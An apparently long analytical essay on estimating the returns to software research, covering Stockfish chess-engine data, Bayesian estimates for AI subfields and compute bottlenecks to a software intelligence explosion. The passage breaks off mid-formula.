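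Dividing by wages may still overstate the growth in research input. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If the newcomers in the example are half as productive as the original staff, effective input rises only 1.5-fold and r becomes 3.4. Dividing by wages could instead understate the growth if high salaries attract unusually good people.

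Patents have dates, named inventors and detailed subject classes, but the number filed depends on the law as well as on research. If a court or parliament makes software easier to patent, filings can jump while the amount of research stays the same. Efficiency would then hardly respond to the apparent jump in input, and a fit of the Jones law would give too low a λ. Economists also use patents to measure research output, so it is unclear whether to treat them as an input or an output.

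### Narrow and broad inputs

Even a perfect database would leave open whose work to count. Suppose the efficiency of some program doubles five times in ten years. Over the same period, the number of specialists who work on such programs rises from 100 to 10,000, while the wider field, including the specialists, grows from 20,000 to 60,000 people. The number of specialists has doubled 6.6 times, so counting only them gives

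r = 5 / 6.6 = 0.75.

The wider field has doubled 1.6 times, so counting everyone gives

r = 5 / 1.6 = 3.2.

Both calculations use correct head counts and the same record of progress, but one puts r well below the threshold of 1 and the other puts it far above.

Researchers outside a field usually contribute something to it through spillovers, which are benefits to one field from research in another, but they contribute less than specialists do. One can allow for this by giving each outsider a fraction of a specialist's weight. Counting only the specialists assumes that outsiders contribute nothing, and counting everyone equally assumes that they contribute as much as specialists.

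| Weight of each outsider | Effective researchers at the start | Effective researchers after ten years | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,500 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 2,090 | 15,000 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3.2 |

A weight of 10 per cent more than doubles r, because the outsiders initially outnumber the specialists by 199 to 1. Spillovers therefore matter most in young fields, such as deep learning for computer vision in 2012.

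Fields with output records show clear spillovers. Koch and colleagues list conflict analysis, a way of learning from dead ends in a search, among the advances in mixed-integer solvers. Developers adapted it from SAT solvers, where learning from conflicts had sharply improved performance around 2000. In computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu mention new compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip, and software libraries from chip makers. The engineers who wrote these tools may never have published a paper on vision.

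Any weight given to such contributions is hard to justify with data. Erdil and colleagues say that, ideally, one would try several input series and keep the one that best explains how the rate of progress varied over time. This requires a detailed output record, so they could not make the comparison for the four fields where they had only an average growth rate. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the choice of input, which they made by judgement.

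The table lists the main records. For mixed-integer programming, Erdil and colleagues did not construct an input series.

| Field | Output | Input | Frequency of output data | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute to train to a given accuracy: halves every 9 months, 2012 to 2022 | Authors on vision and deep learning | One average rate | Very narrow input from a tiny base |
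| Reinforcement learning | Frames of play to match DQN: halve every 11 months, 2015 to 2019 | Authors on reinforcement learning | One average rate | Ignores computation per frame |
| SAT solvers | Problems solved in 15 minutes; inferred doubling every 2 years, 1997 to 2018 | Authors on SAT | Two dates | Rate borrowed from Moore's law |
| Linear programming | Running time on one computer: 9 times faster in 20 years | Authors on linear programming | Two dates | Input omits unpublished commercial work |
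| Mixed-integer programming | Running time: halves every 13 months to 3.5 years, depending on the study | None | Every release, in Bixby's series | Studies disagree threefold on the rate |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computation saved at equal playing strength | Tests run each day | About 255 measurements, 2013 to 2024 | A single program |

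## What does the Stockfish chess engine show?

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed in public since 2008. It is far stronger than any human player. To choose a move, it searches through sequences of possible moves by both players and scores the positions they lead to. It can score millions of positions a second, but the possibilities multiply so quickly that a complete search would reach only about eight to ten half-moves ahead. It therefore skips most moves that look bad. The Stockfish project's FAQ estimates that in a deep search, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per position, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

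An engine with more time searches deeper and plays better, so one can measure a gain in software efficiency by how much extra time the old version needs to play as well as the new one.

### Ratings and tests

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings, Δ, predicts the stronger player's share of the points in a match, where a draw is worth half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

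A lead of 100 rating points predicts that an engine will score 64 per cent of the available game points. Draws between strong engines keep rating gaps small. An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is clearly better than its opponent, but leads by only about 60 rating points. Testers often start games from positions that favour one side, which reduces draws and widens the rating gaps.

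Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested their changes on Fishtest, a public system that runs on computers lent by volunteers. A developer submits changed code, and these computers play it against an older version until the result is statistically clear. *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, describes the usual sequence of a test in short games followed by one in long games. In a short game each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and in a long game it has six times as much. The tests are so sensitive that a change that makes the program just 0.7 per cent faster has an even chance of passing in long games.

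### From rating points to software efficiency

Erdil and colleagues convert a rating gain, ΔE, into a gain in software efficiency with the formula

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 143).

A doubling of efficiency corresponds to 143 × ln 2, or about 99 points, and a fourfold gain to about 198.

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, lists the gains reported for each release. Stockfish 12 was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11, which gives

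exp(130 / 143) = 2.5.

By this formula, Stockfish 11 would have needed two and a half times as long to play as well as Stockfish 12. The three releases before Stockfish 12 gained about 45, 50 and 50 Elo points. Together, those gains are equivalent to 2.8 times as much thinking time, achieved in a little over three years.

The figure of 143 comes from *Useful data*, a page where Stockfish's developers collect measurements. In long games, making the program 1 per cent faster adds 1.43 points. One per cent is about 0.01 in natural logarithms, so a full logarithmic unit corresponds to 143 points. In short games, a 1 per cent speed-up adds 2.10 points. If the formula used 210 instead of 143, the same 130 points would represent only a 1.9-fold gain. The developers offer this rule for speed-ups below about 5 per cent, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to a record in which efficiency rose more than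 a hundredfold.

### The record

The output series has 255 dated values, which Erdil and colleagues calculated from matches that the Stockfish project plays regularly to track its progress. They measure research input by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. This is better than counting publications because it includes failed ideas. They date the record from 2013 to 2024, but list their sources as accessed in July 2023, so the record probably ends then.

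Most of the gains are small, with one large exception. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. That August, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that a small neural network could now do this job. The idea came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions. Since a typical move changes only part of the board, the program recalculates only part of the network, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. In a test of 60,000 short games, the new version was 93 points stronger, give or take about 2. By the formula with 143, this one change nearly doubled the engine's efficiency.

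### Fitting the Jones law

The Jones law has an exact solution for the period between two measurements, A₁ and A₂:

A₂^β − A₁^β = βθJ, where J = ∫ I^λ dt.

J is the research done in that period. It adds up the daily test counts, each raised to the power λ. The law makes A^β rise in strict proportion to J, but real progress also depends on luck. Erdil and colleagues therefore let the rise vary at random around its expected size. For short periods, their version is approximately

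(A₂^β − A₁^β) / β ~ Stable(κ, μJ, c A₁^(β−β/κ) J^(1/κ)).

"Stable" refers to a family of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. The term μJ sets the typical amount of progress, and the last term sets how widely progress varies around it. The parameter κ (kappa) determines how common extreme results are. The distribution is a bell curve when κ is 2, and lower values allow occasional large jumps, which in this model go only upwards. A bell curve would make the 2020 jump almost impossible, so fitting one to the data would distort the estimates of β and λ.

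Erdil and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. For any values of β, λ, μ, c and κ, the model gives a probability for each rise in the record. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and they search by computer for the values that maximize it. To measure how precise the estimates are, they repeat the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data.

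| | Estimate | Standard error | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the tests raises the growth rate by 31 per cent |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Doubling efficiency lowers the growth rate of a given effort by 28 per cent |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling the tests eventually raises efficiency by 77 per cent |

An r of 0.825 is just below the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. If AI research had these exponents and AI systems did all of it on constant hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take 6 per cent longer than the last. The eleventh doubling would take about 1.8 times as long as the first.

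The estimate is also only 1.2 standard errors below 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12, and the true value has about a 12 per cent chance of being above 1. Epoch AI calls the result "weak evidence" against runaway growth, which seems right even before considering any problems with the data.

The evidence that testing matters at all is stronger. If the number of tests had no influence on progress (λ = 0), an improvement in fit as large as the one Erdil and colleagues found would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. For the US economy, the corresponding figure was 130 in 1,000. They also fitted the model with and without the influence of testing to the first 80 per cent of the record, and compared how well each version predicted the rest. The version with testing made the later data about 16 times as probable (a difference of 2.79 natural-log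 units), which Erdil and colleagues describe as a slight advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the jump of 2020 would fall in the first part. With an earlier cut-off, both versions would have predicted almost no jumps, and the comparison would have depended on which one gave the 2020 jump a higher probability.

The standard error of 0.15 depends on the model describing luck correctly. In the model, each unit of research has its own luck. One could instead assume that all research done at the same time shares the same luck, and theory does not determine which assumption is right. Erdil and colleagues say this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r in practice.

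### Why the growth-rate ratio is three times too high

Stockfish's efficiency grew at a rate of 0.55 a year and the number of tests grew at 0.23, so the ratio of the growth rates is 0.55 / 0.23, or about 2.4. An analyst with only these two averages would conclude that chess research is far above the threshold.

The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth equals r only once efficiency growth has settled at the rate its input can sustain. With the fitted r of 0.825, input growth of 0.23 a year can sustain efficiency growth of 0.825 × 0.23, or 0.19 a year. The actual rate was almost three times that. Under the fitted law, the difference comes from easy gains early on.

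Putting the fitted exponents into the law without the random part shows this. If input grows smoothly at 0.23 a year for ten years and efficiency growth averages 0.55, efficiency growth has to start at about 1.6 and fall to about 0.3, and it would still be falling towards 0.19 when the ten years ended. Stockfish did improve quickly at first, by about 120 points in the first year of Fishtest compared with an average of about 79 a year, but less quickly than this smooth version implies.

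The low value of λ makes the problem worse. At 0.39, a day with four times as many tests counts for only 1.7 times as much, so years of earlier work still make up much of J. If λ were large, J would depend almost entirely on the most recent and largest inputs, and efficiency would keep pace with them.

### Do rating points understate later progress?

*Useful data* also includes a check on the conversion from rating points to efficiency. The developers measured the efficiency gain without the formula by giving Stockfish 14, from 2021, more time than Stockfish 17 until the two were evenly matched. The table compares the results with the gains the formula gives for the same two versions.

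| Length of games | Starting positions | Lead of Stockfish 17 | Gain by the formula | Extra time Stockfish 14 needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Lopsided | 165 points | 3.2-fold | About 6-fold |
| Short | Ordinary | 108 points | 2.1-fold | About 6-fold |
| Long | Lopsided | 164 points | 3.1-fold | About 16-fold |
| Long | Ordinary | 72 points | 1.6-fold | About 16-fold |

The formula underestimates the gain in every row. In long games from lopsided positions, Stockfish 14 still lost by 46 points with eight times as much time, and the developers put the break-even point at 16 times. The formula's estimate also depends on the starting positions, which have little effect on how much time the older version needs to break even. The gain is larger in long games than in short ones, so these improvements are scale-dependent, like those in language model training.

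The effect on r can be large. Suppose every gain in the record, measured in logarithms, should be k times as big. Replacing A with A^k in the Jones law leaves λ unchanged and divides β by k, which multiplies r by k. For the long games from lopsided positions, k is ln 16 / ln 3.1, or about 2.4, and r would be 2.0. For the short ones, k is about 1.5 and r would be 1.3.

These corrections are probably too large to apply to the whole record, because they come from recent versions, and extra time used to be worth more rating points. In very short games from lopsided positions, a 20 per cent difference in thinking time was worth 38 points for Stockfish 7 but only 25 for Stockfish 15. A constant of 143 therefore understates later gains relative to earlier ones. This makes progress appear to slow more than it did, which raises the estimate of β and lowers r. This is the clearest reason to think the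 estimate of 0.825 for r is too low. However, if the right constant were 210 throughout and the rating gains were unchanged, r would fall to 0.56.

### When effort follows promise

The fit treats the number of tests as a cause of progress, but developers may also run more tests because they expect progress, a problem economists call endogeneity.

Suppose extra tests have no effect. In an ordinary month, efficiency rises by 2 per cent. In a month when someone has found a promising new approach, it rises by 4 per cent, and developers run twice as many tests because they are excited. A fit to these months would give a λ of 1, although the true value is 0. The estimate of r would also be too high.

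Something like this may have happened in 2020. The announcement of the neural network predicted rapid improvement in its performance and "an exciting time for computer chess". This very likely attracted contributors. But the bias can go the other way. If developers try more ideas when progress has stalled, busy months will look unproductive, and the fit will underestimate λ and r. Erdil and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger, and they say that endogeneity could overturn their finding that testing influences progress.

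The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. If a volunteer who lends thousands of processors lost power for a month, the number of tests would fall for a reason unrelated to how promising the ideas were. Comparing progress in that month with other months would give a fairer estimate of λ. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort does not depend on how promising the ideas are. A power failure would also let researchers estimate only the returns to machine time, since the developers would keep having ideas.

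### What a count of tests measures

A completed test requires both an idea and computing time, so the number of completed tests can rise because volunteers lend more computers, even if developers have no more ideas than before. The Stockfish project announced with version 16 that Fishtest could now use tens of thousands of processor cores, and in the notes for version 17.1 it called the reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". Fishtest also runs jobs that automatically adjust the program's numerical settings, and these need a lot of computing time but little human thought.

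If the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, an input measure that included both would grow more slowly than the test count Erdil and colleagues used, and r would be higher. But some inputs grew faster than the test count. Developers train the neural networks on graphics processors outside Fishtest, and this work hardly existed for Stockfish before 2020. Tests may also have become longer, because smaller improvements and more frequent draws require more games for a clear result. Including either would lower r. Random error in the count, such as a day on which many trivial tests finish, tends to lower the estimates of λ and r, because it weakens the link between measured effort and progress.

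The shogi programmers' work is missing too. The model treats the 2020 jump as luck, and because it allows for rare extreme results, the jump has little influence on β and λ. The estimate of r mostly describes ordinary improvement between breakthroughs. Even with that allowance, simulations of the fitted model seldom produce a jump as large. A field that regularly received outside ideas with effects this large would progress faster than the fitted law predicts, but one case in ten years is too little evidence to estimate how much faster.

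Chess is also unusually easy to research. Developers agree on a single score and can play tens of thousands of games to confirm a tiny gain. An AI laboratory cannot repeat a large training run thousands of times to detect a 0.7 per cent improvement. Easy testing speeds up progress, but mainly by raising the constant θ, which does not affect r. It would make r higher in chess than in AI only if it also kept progress from getting harder, for instance by letting developers collect small gains after the large ones had run out. A chess engine's task does not change, which may make r lower, and the Stockfish record is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

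### Later use of the estimate

No later study appears to have fitted the Stockfish data again. Ho and Whitfill re-estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, but left out chess, even though they note that the chess output data are of much higher quality.

Other researchers have used the original results in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes the chess estimate and its standard error. It finds the evidence inconclusive, and concludes that software returns could still be high enough for hyperbolic growth and that developers should prepare for this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead uses an r of 1.25 for software. It cites the same study and names computer vision and chess as examples of the fields the study covers. With GATE's λ of 0.4, this r gives a β of 0.32.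 The chess estimate alone would give a β of 0.48 and put the model's default on the other side of the threshold.

A new fit could use more than three additional years of data. Stockfish 18 is up to 46 rating points stronger than version 17, and the ratings and the Fishtest log are public. Researchers could also avoid converting rating points by giving an older version enough extra time to match a newer one, as the developers did with versions 14 and 17.

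## What can be inferred where only average growth is known?

Outside chess, analysts have only one average growth rate for each field's efficiency, measured over a period of 4 to 21 years, and a count of authors for the same period. These data cannot determine the three constants of the Jones law, because infinitely many combinations of θ, β and λ fit them perfectly.

Erdil and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of the constants, called the prior, and revises it using the data to give the posterior. The method gives an answer even with a single observation, but the less data there is, the more the answer depends on the prior.

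### From prior to posterior

Erdil and colleagues give β and λ the same broad prior, a half-Cauchy distribution. It allows only positive values and has a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is λ divided by β, its prior is broader still, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. Without any data, r is therefore equally likely to be above or below 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

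The next step is a version of the Jones law that includes luck:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the ordinary law. In the second, dW is a small random step and σ sets how much luck matters. The exponents are half as large as in the first term, so random variation grows with the square root of expected progress. The same happens when progress is the sum of many small, independent results, where a hundred times as many results produce only ten times as much variation. Unlike the model for Stockfish, this one has no sudden large jumps, but it has an exact formula for the probability of any given gain over a long period.

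Erdil and colleagues then bring in the observation. For each combination of constants, the formula gives the probability of the gain that the field actually made, and Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the recorded gain

Even when only average growth is known, extreme values of r become much less likely. In linear programming, the number of authors rose about 4.3-fold in 20 years. If growth was steady, efficiency should have risen by a factor of 4.3 to the power r. An r of 1.5 then predicts a gain of about 9-fold, which matches the observed gain, while an r of 10 predicts about two million-fold and an r of 0.1 predicts 16 per cent.

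Finally, a computer draws many combinations from the posterior and calculates r for each. The table gives the results next to the growth-rate ratios.

| Field | Growth-rate ratio | Median r | 90% interval for r | Median λ | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 2.14 | 0.65 |
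| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.26 | 1.29 |

In the prior, the top of the 90 per cent interval for r was about 1,400 times the bottom. For computer vision, one observation reduces that ratio to three. The observation narrows the ranges for the separate exponents far less, and λ could still be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.0 and β from 0.22 to 4.1.

All four medians are above 1, but Epoch AI describes this in its summary as not statistically significant. That is fair for three of the fields, but for SAT solvers the whole 90 per cent interval lies above 1, so the posterior probability that r exceeds 1 is more than 95 per cent. This result depends on the two-year doubling time taken from Moore's law. With the slower estimate of 4.6 years, the growth-rate ratio would fall to 1.8 and the interval would almost certainly include 1.

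Linear programming is the least informative case. The median for r moved only from 1 to 1.08, so the record hardly changes the odds that r is above the threshold.

### The assumed time scale

The priors for β and λ are broad, but the method also needs a prior for θ, which determines how fast the field was progressing when the record began. Because θ depends on the unit of time, a value of 1 could mean that efficiency initially grew at 100 per cent a year or at 100 per cent a decade. Erdil and colleagues therefore have to choose a time scale before they can say what value is typical, and they warn that this choice matters a good deal. If progress turns out much slower than the time scale implies, the method attributes some of the shortfall to diminishing returns and lowers its estimate of r.

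In linear programming, the estimate of r can depend heavily on the time scale. Suppose λ is 1, luck plays no part, and θ takes its typical value. With a time scale of one year, efficiency grows very fast at first, so progress must get harder quickly for efficiency to end up only 9-fold higher after 20 years. This requires an r of about 0.5. With a time scale of ten years, the same record gives an r of about 1.7.

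Erdil and colleagues do not use a fixed number of years. They set the time scale so that a typical field starts at the rate its input can sustain, because they see steady exponential growth in many fields. To see what this choice does, set efficiency and the number of authors to 1 at the start, and let A and I be their values at the end. If the number of authors grows steadily and efficiency starts out growing at s times the sustainable rate, the Jones law without luck gives

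A^β = 1 + s (I^λ − 1).

When s is 1, this becomes A = I^r, and the growth-rate ratio is exactly right. The prior is centred roughly on s = 1, which is one reason the medians are fairly close to the growth-rate ratios. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the ratios are right.

The table shows the value of r that each record implies for other starting rates. The first three columns of results assume that λ is 1. The last column uses the values from the Stockfish fit, where λ is 0.39 and efficiency initially grew almost nine times as fast as testing could sustain.

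| Field | Rise in authors | Rise in efficiency | s = 1/3 | s = 1 | s = 3 | Stockfish values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 590-fold | 10,000-fold | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.2-fold | 21-fold | 3.01 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| SAT solvers | 5.7-fold | 1,400-fold | 7.69 | 4.17 | 2.68 | 1.27 |
| Linear programming | 4.3-fold | 9-fold | 2.97 | 1.51 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

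If the other fields had developed like Stockfish, three of the four would be below the threshold. Nobody knows whether they did, and the Stockfish values are extreme. But the growth-rate ratio was badly wrong in the only field with a detailed record, which is a reason to distrust a prior centred on the ratio being right.

The table also shows why computer vision has the narrowest interval. Its input count rose several hundredfold, and the starting rate affects the result less when input grows that much. But the count rose that much only because it covers so little. This limited coverage is the estimate's main weakness, and it also makes the estimate look precise.

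For linear programming, Bixby's older measurements give some outside evidence about the starting rate. If efficiency was still doubling every 1.4 years when the later record began, and λ is 1, then r is about 0.6. This estimate is rough, but the slowdown suggests that r is below the growth-rate ratio of 1.51.

If λ is 1, the three starting rates in the table imply that solvers halfway through the 20 years would have been 2.5, 3.0 or 3.8 times as fast as at the start. Running solvers from around 2010 on the same problems would help show which is closest, although luck and the unknown λ would still leave the answer uncertain.

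### Implausible exponents

The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, although the stepping-on-toes effect that Ord describes should keep it at or below 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, but hope the ratio is still reasonably reliable when the separate exponents are not.

The growth record constrains the ratio r far more than it constrains the exponents λ and β. But forecasts of how fast AI progress would accelerate also use the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration within about 17 months, using Ho and Whitfill's average λ of 1.40. With r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months if λ is 1, and about four and a half years if λ is 0.4, which is close to the Stockfish value. The data from these fields are not enough to choose among these three values of λ.

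### Language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex classifies under both natural language processing (C204321447) and deep learning (C108583219).

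Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues list these intervals without naming the fields, but the narrower one is probably for computer vision, as in the earlier study. They also describe the input as the number of unique authors, whereas Ho and Whitfill describe it in their appendix as the number of papers. If it was papers, that may explain why both intervals are somewhat lower than in 2024 even though the subject codes for these two fields did not change.

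The result for language models is the most relevant to frontier AI, and at face value it favours an intelligence explosion. But when Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of papers, their estimate was 0.96, about half as large. Both calculations take software progress from studies of AI training, so most of the difference probably comes from the measure of research effort.

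Forecasters have nevertheless relied on this kind of estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both it and Forethought's 2025 article on the same subject draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 figures. Agreement between such forecasts is therefore not independent evidence about r.

### What the intervals leave out

A 90 per cent interval from this method is correct only if the model and the data are correct. With a single observation, Erdil and colleagues could not check, as they had for Stockfish, whether research effort influenced progress. The prior also allows only positive values of λ, so the method assumes that more authors bring more progress. It would produce a posterior for r even if the number of authors had no effect.

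The method also treats the growth figures as exact. For computer vision, uncertainty about the doubling time alone would allow a growth-rate ratio from 0.52 to 3.3, a wider range than the published interval for r. Uncertainty about whom to count as a researcher would widen the range further.

An average rate also doesn't show when progress happened. Ho and Whitfill assume that software improved at a constant pace, though they consider the evidence for this weak. The assumption looks wrong for reinforcement learning, where progress came mainly in one burst. Four years of data containing a single burst are a poor basis for estimating a long-run ratio, whatever the statistical method.

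Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and say that their intervals understate the real uncertainty. They still prefer the Bayesian method to dividing growth rates, because both depend on the same model and only the Bayesian method quantifies uncertainty. That is a good reason to use it, but the improvement is mostly in the intervals, because the central estimates still depend on the assumption that growth began at a sustainable rate.

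### Why Epoch AI gives chess more weight

Epoch AI puts more weight on Stockfish than on computer vision or reinforcement learning because the Stockfish data are the best, even though chess is further from frontier AI. Those data were detailed enough to show that the growth-rate ratio for Stockfish was three times too high. Erdil and colleagues could not have detected such an error in the other fields, where the data are less detailed.

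The standard error of 0.15, however, applies only to chess. The chess estimate can give a rough idea of r in other fields of software if r varies between fields as much as the five growth-rate ratios do. Combining that variation with the standard error gives a 90 per cent range of about 0.4 to 1.8 for r in another field, and a chance of about one in three that it is above 1, compared with about 12 per cent for Stockfish. Some of the variation between the ratios is measurement error, which makes this range too wide, but frontier AI research may differ from all five fields by more than they differ from each other.

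If we allow for differences between fields, the chess estimate is not much more precise than the estimates for AI subfields, so there is no strong reason to let it override them. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate extra weight but does not treat it as decisive either. In its summary, Epoch AI considers it very plausible that r is above 1 for software, but adds that the data are not strong evidence that software progress alone could produce runaway growth.

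## Does AI's need for computing power weaken the comparison?

Every estimate of r for AI covers years in which researchers and computing power both grew. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant. If some past progress came from extra computing power, the published values of r overstate what extra researchers could achieve without it.

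Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, since the r of 0.825 for Stockfish also rests on the assumption that machine time grows along with ideas. But a Stockfish developer can test an idea at full size, in games that last a few minutes. AI researchers usually try ideas on models far smaller than the one they finally train, and they may need larger experiments as that model grows. The records of chess engines and solvers can't be used to estimate how much this would slow research.

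### Sharing the credit with compute

Ho and Whitfill calculate how large the correction could be. They combine experimental compute K and labour L in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other:

research input = K^ε L^(1−ε)

With their weight of two thirds on compute, doubling labour alone raises research input by only 26 per cent. Suppose AI does all the research on constant hardware. Labour then grows in proportion to efficiency A while K stays the same, so research input grows as A^(1−ε), and the Jones law gives

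growth rate of A ∝ A^((1−ε)λ − β).

Progress accelerates only if (1−ε)λ exceeds β, or equivalently if (1−ε)r exceeds 1. With ε at two thirds, the effective returns are a third of r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.40 and 0.63, well below 1. Even the top of their 90 per cent interval for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07, only just above it.

The weight on compute makes a large difference here, although it made little difference to r itself when Ho and Whitfill estimated r from OpenAI's inputs. The last row of the table uses the weight implied by Josh You's higher estimate of OpenAI's research compute.

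| Weight on compute (ε) | r needed for acceleration | Effective returns if r = 1.2 | Effective returns if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.87 | 7.7 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The figures for OpenAI show the effect of each part of the correction. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.29. Crediting compute for its share of past progress lowers this to 0.96, and assuming compute stays constant in future lowers it further to 0.32, about a quarter of the original figure.

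Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, efficiency is forecast to rise 64-fold in about 15 months without the correction. With the correction, each doubling takes 46 per cent longer than the last, and the same gain takes seven years.

However, the correction applies to progress after full automation, and the pace could still jump sharply at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a thousandfold rise in labour raises research input tenfold even if compute stays constant. If λ is 1, progress would speed up tenfold and then gradually slow.

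### When constant compute sets a limit

Cobb-Douglas may still be too optimistic, because it allows labour to raise research input without limit. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The usual formula with a constant σ is

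research input = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. Cobb-Douglas is the case in which σ is 1. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute easily enough that the original threshold of r = 1 applies again.

If σ is below 1, constant compute puts a ceiling on research input. When σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes

research input = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L).

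As L grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and research input approaches K/γ. If γ is one half and both inputs start at 1, an unlimited number of researchers can only double research input.

Tom Davidson calculates such limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the fullest reply to the compute objection. He gives compute and labour equal weight, whereas the last column of the table follows Ho and Whitfill in giving compute a weight of two thirds.

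| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.87 | 102-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 58-fold |

Davidson considers a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, so he thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. This reasoning depends on the equal weights. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, a 32-fold limit requires a σ of about 0.9.

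Estimates from other parts of the economy are lower. Epoch AI has cited 0.7 for American manufacturing. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) offers a closer comparison. It covers American research from 1968 to 2019, measures output by patent applications, and estimates a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers. It concludes that the equipment needed to find ideas is scarce, and that ideas themselves have not become harder to find. With equal weights, a σ in this range would limit the speed-up to between 5-fold and 16-fold.

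Forethought gives several reasons not to apply such figures to AI. The figures usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. In Growiec and colleagues' data, for example, capital per researcher roughly doubled in half a century. Over longer periods, firms can also reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, which makes substitution easier. And the data cover increases in the number of workers, not in their ability or speed. These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but substitution could also become harder outside the observed range.

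Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is constant, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier. They find a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. Progress could still accelerate temporarily, until research input nears its ceiling. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his simulation but says it could be a strong complement to labour, so his results describe the case where this ceiling does not matter.

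### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using their data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on the fact that a given amount of computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory always chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Plotting the ratio of compute to labour against the ratio of their prices, both in logarithms, gives a line whose slope is σ. For p they used the rental price of the chips each laboratory probably had, adjusted for speed, and they allowed each laboratory its own constant.

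This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. As compute became cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. In this model, that happens only when compute replaces labour easily.

Their other version assumes that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. The input is then the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can afford,

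E = xK/T

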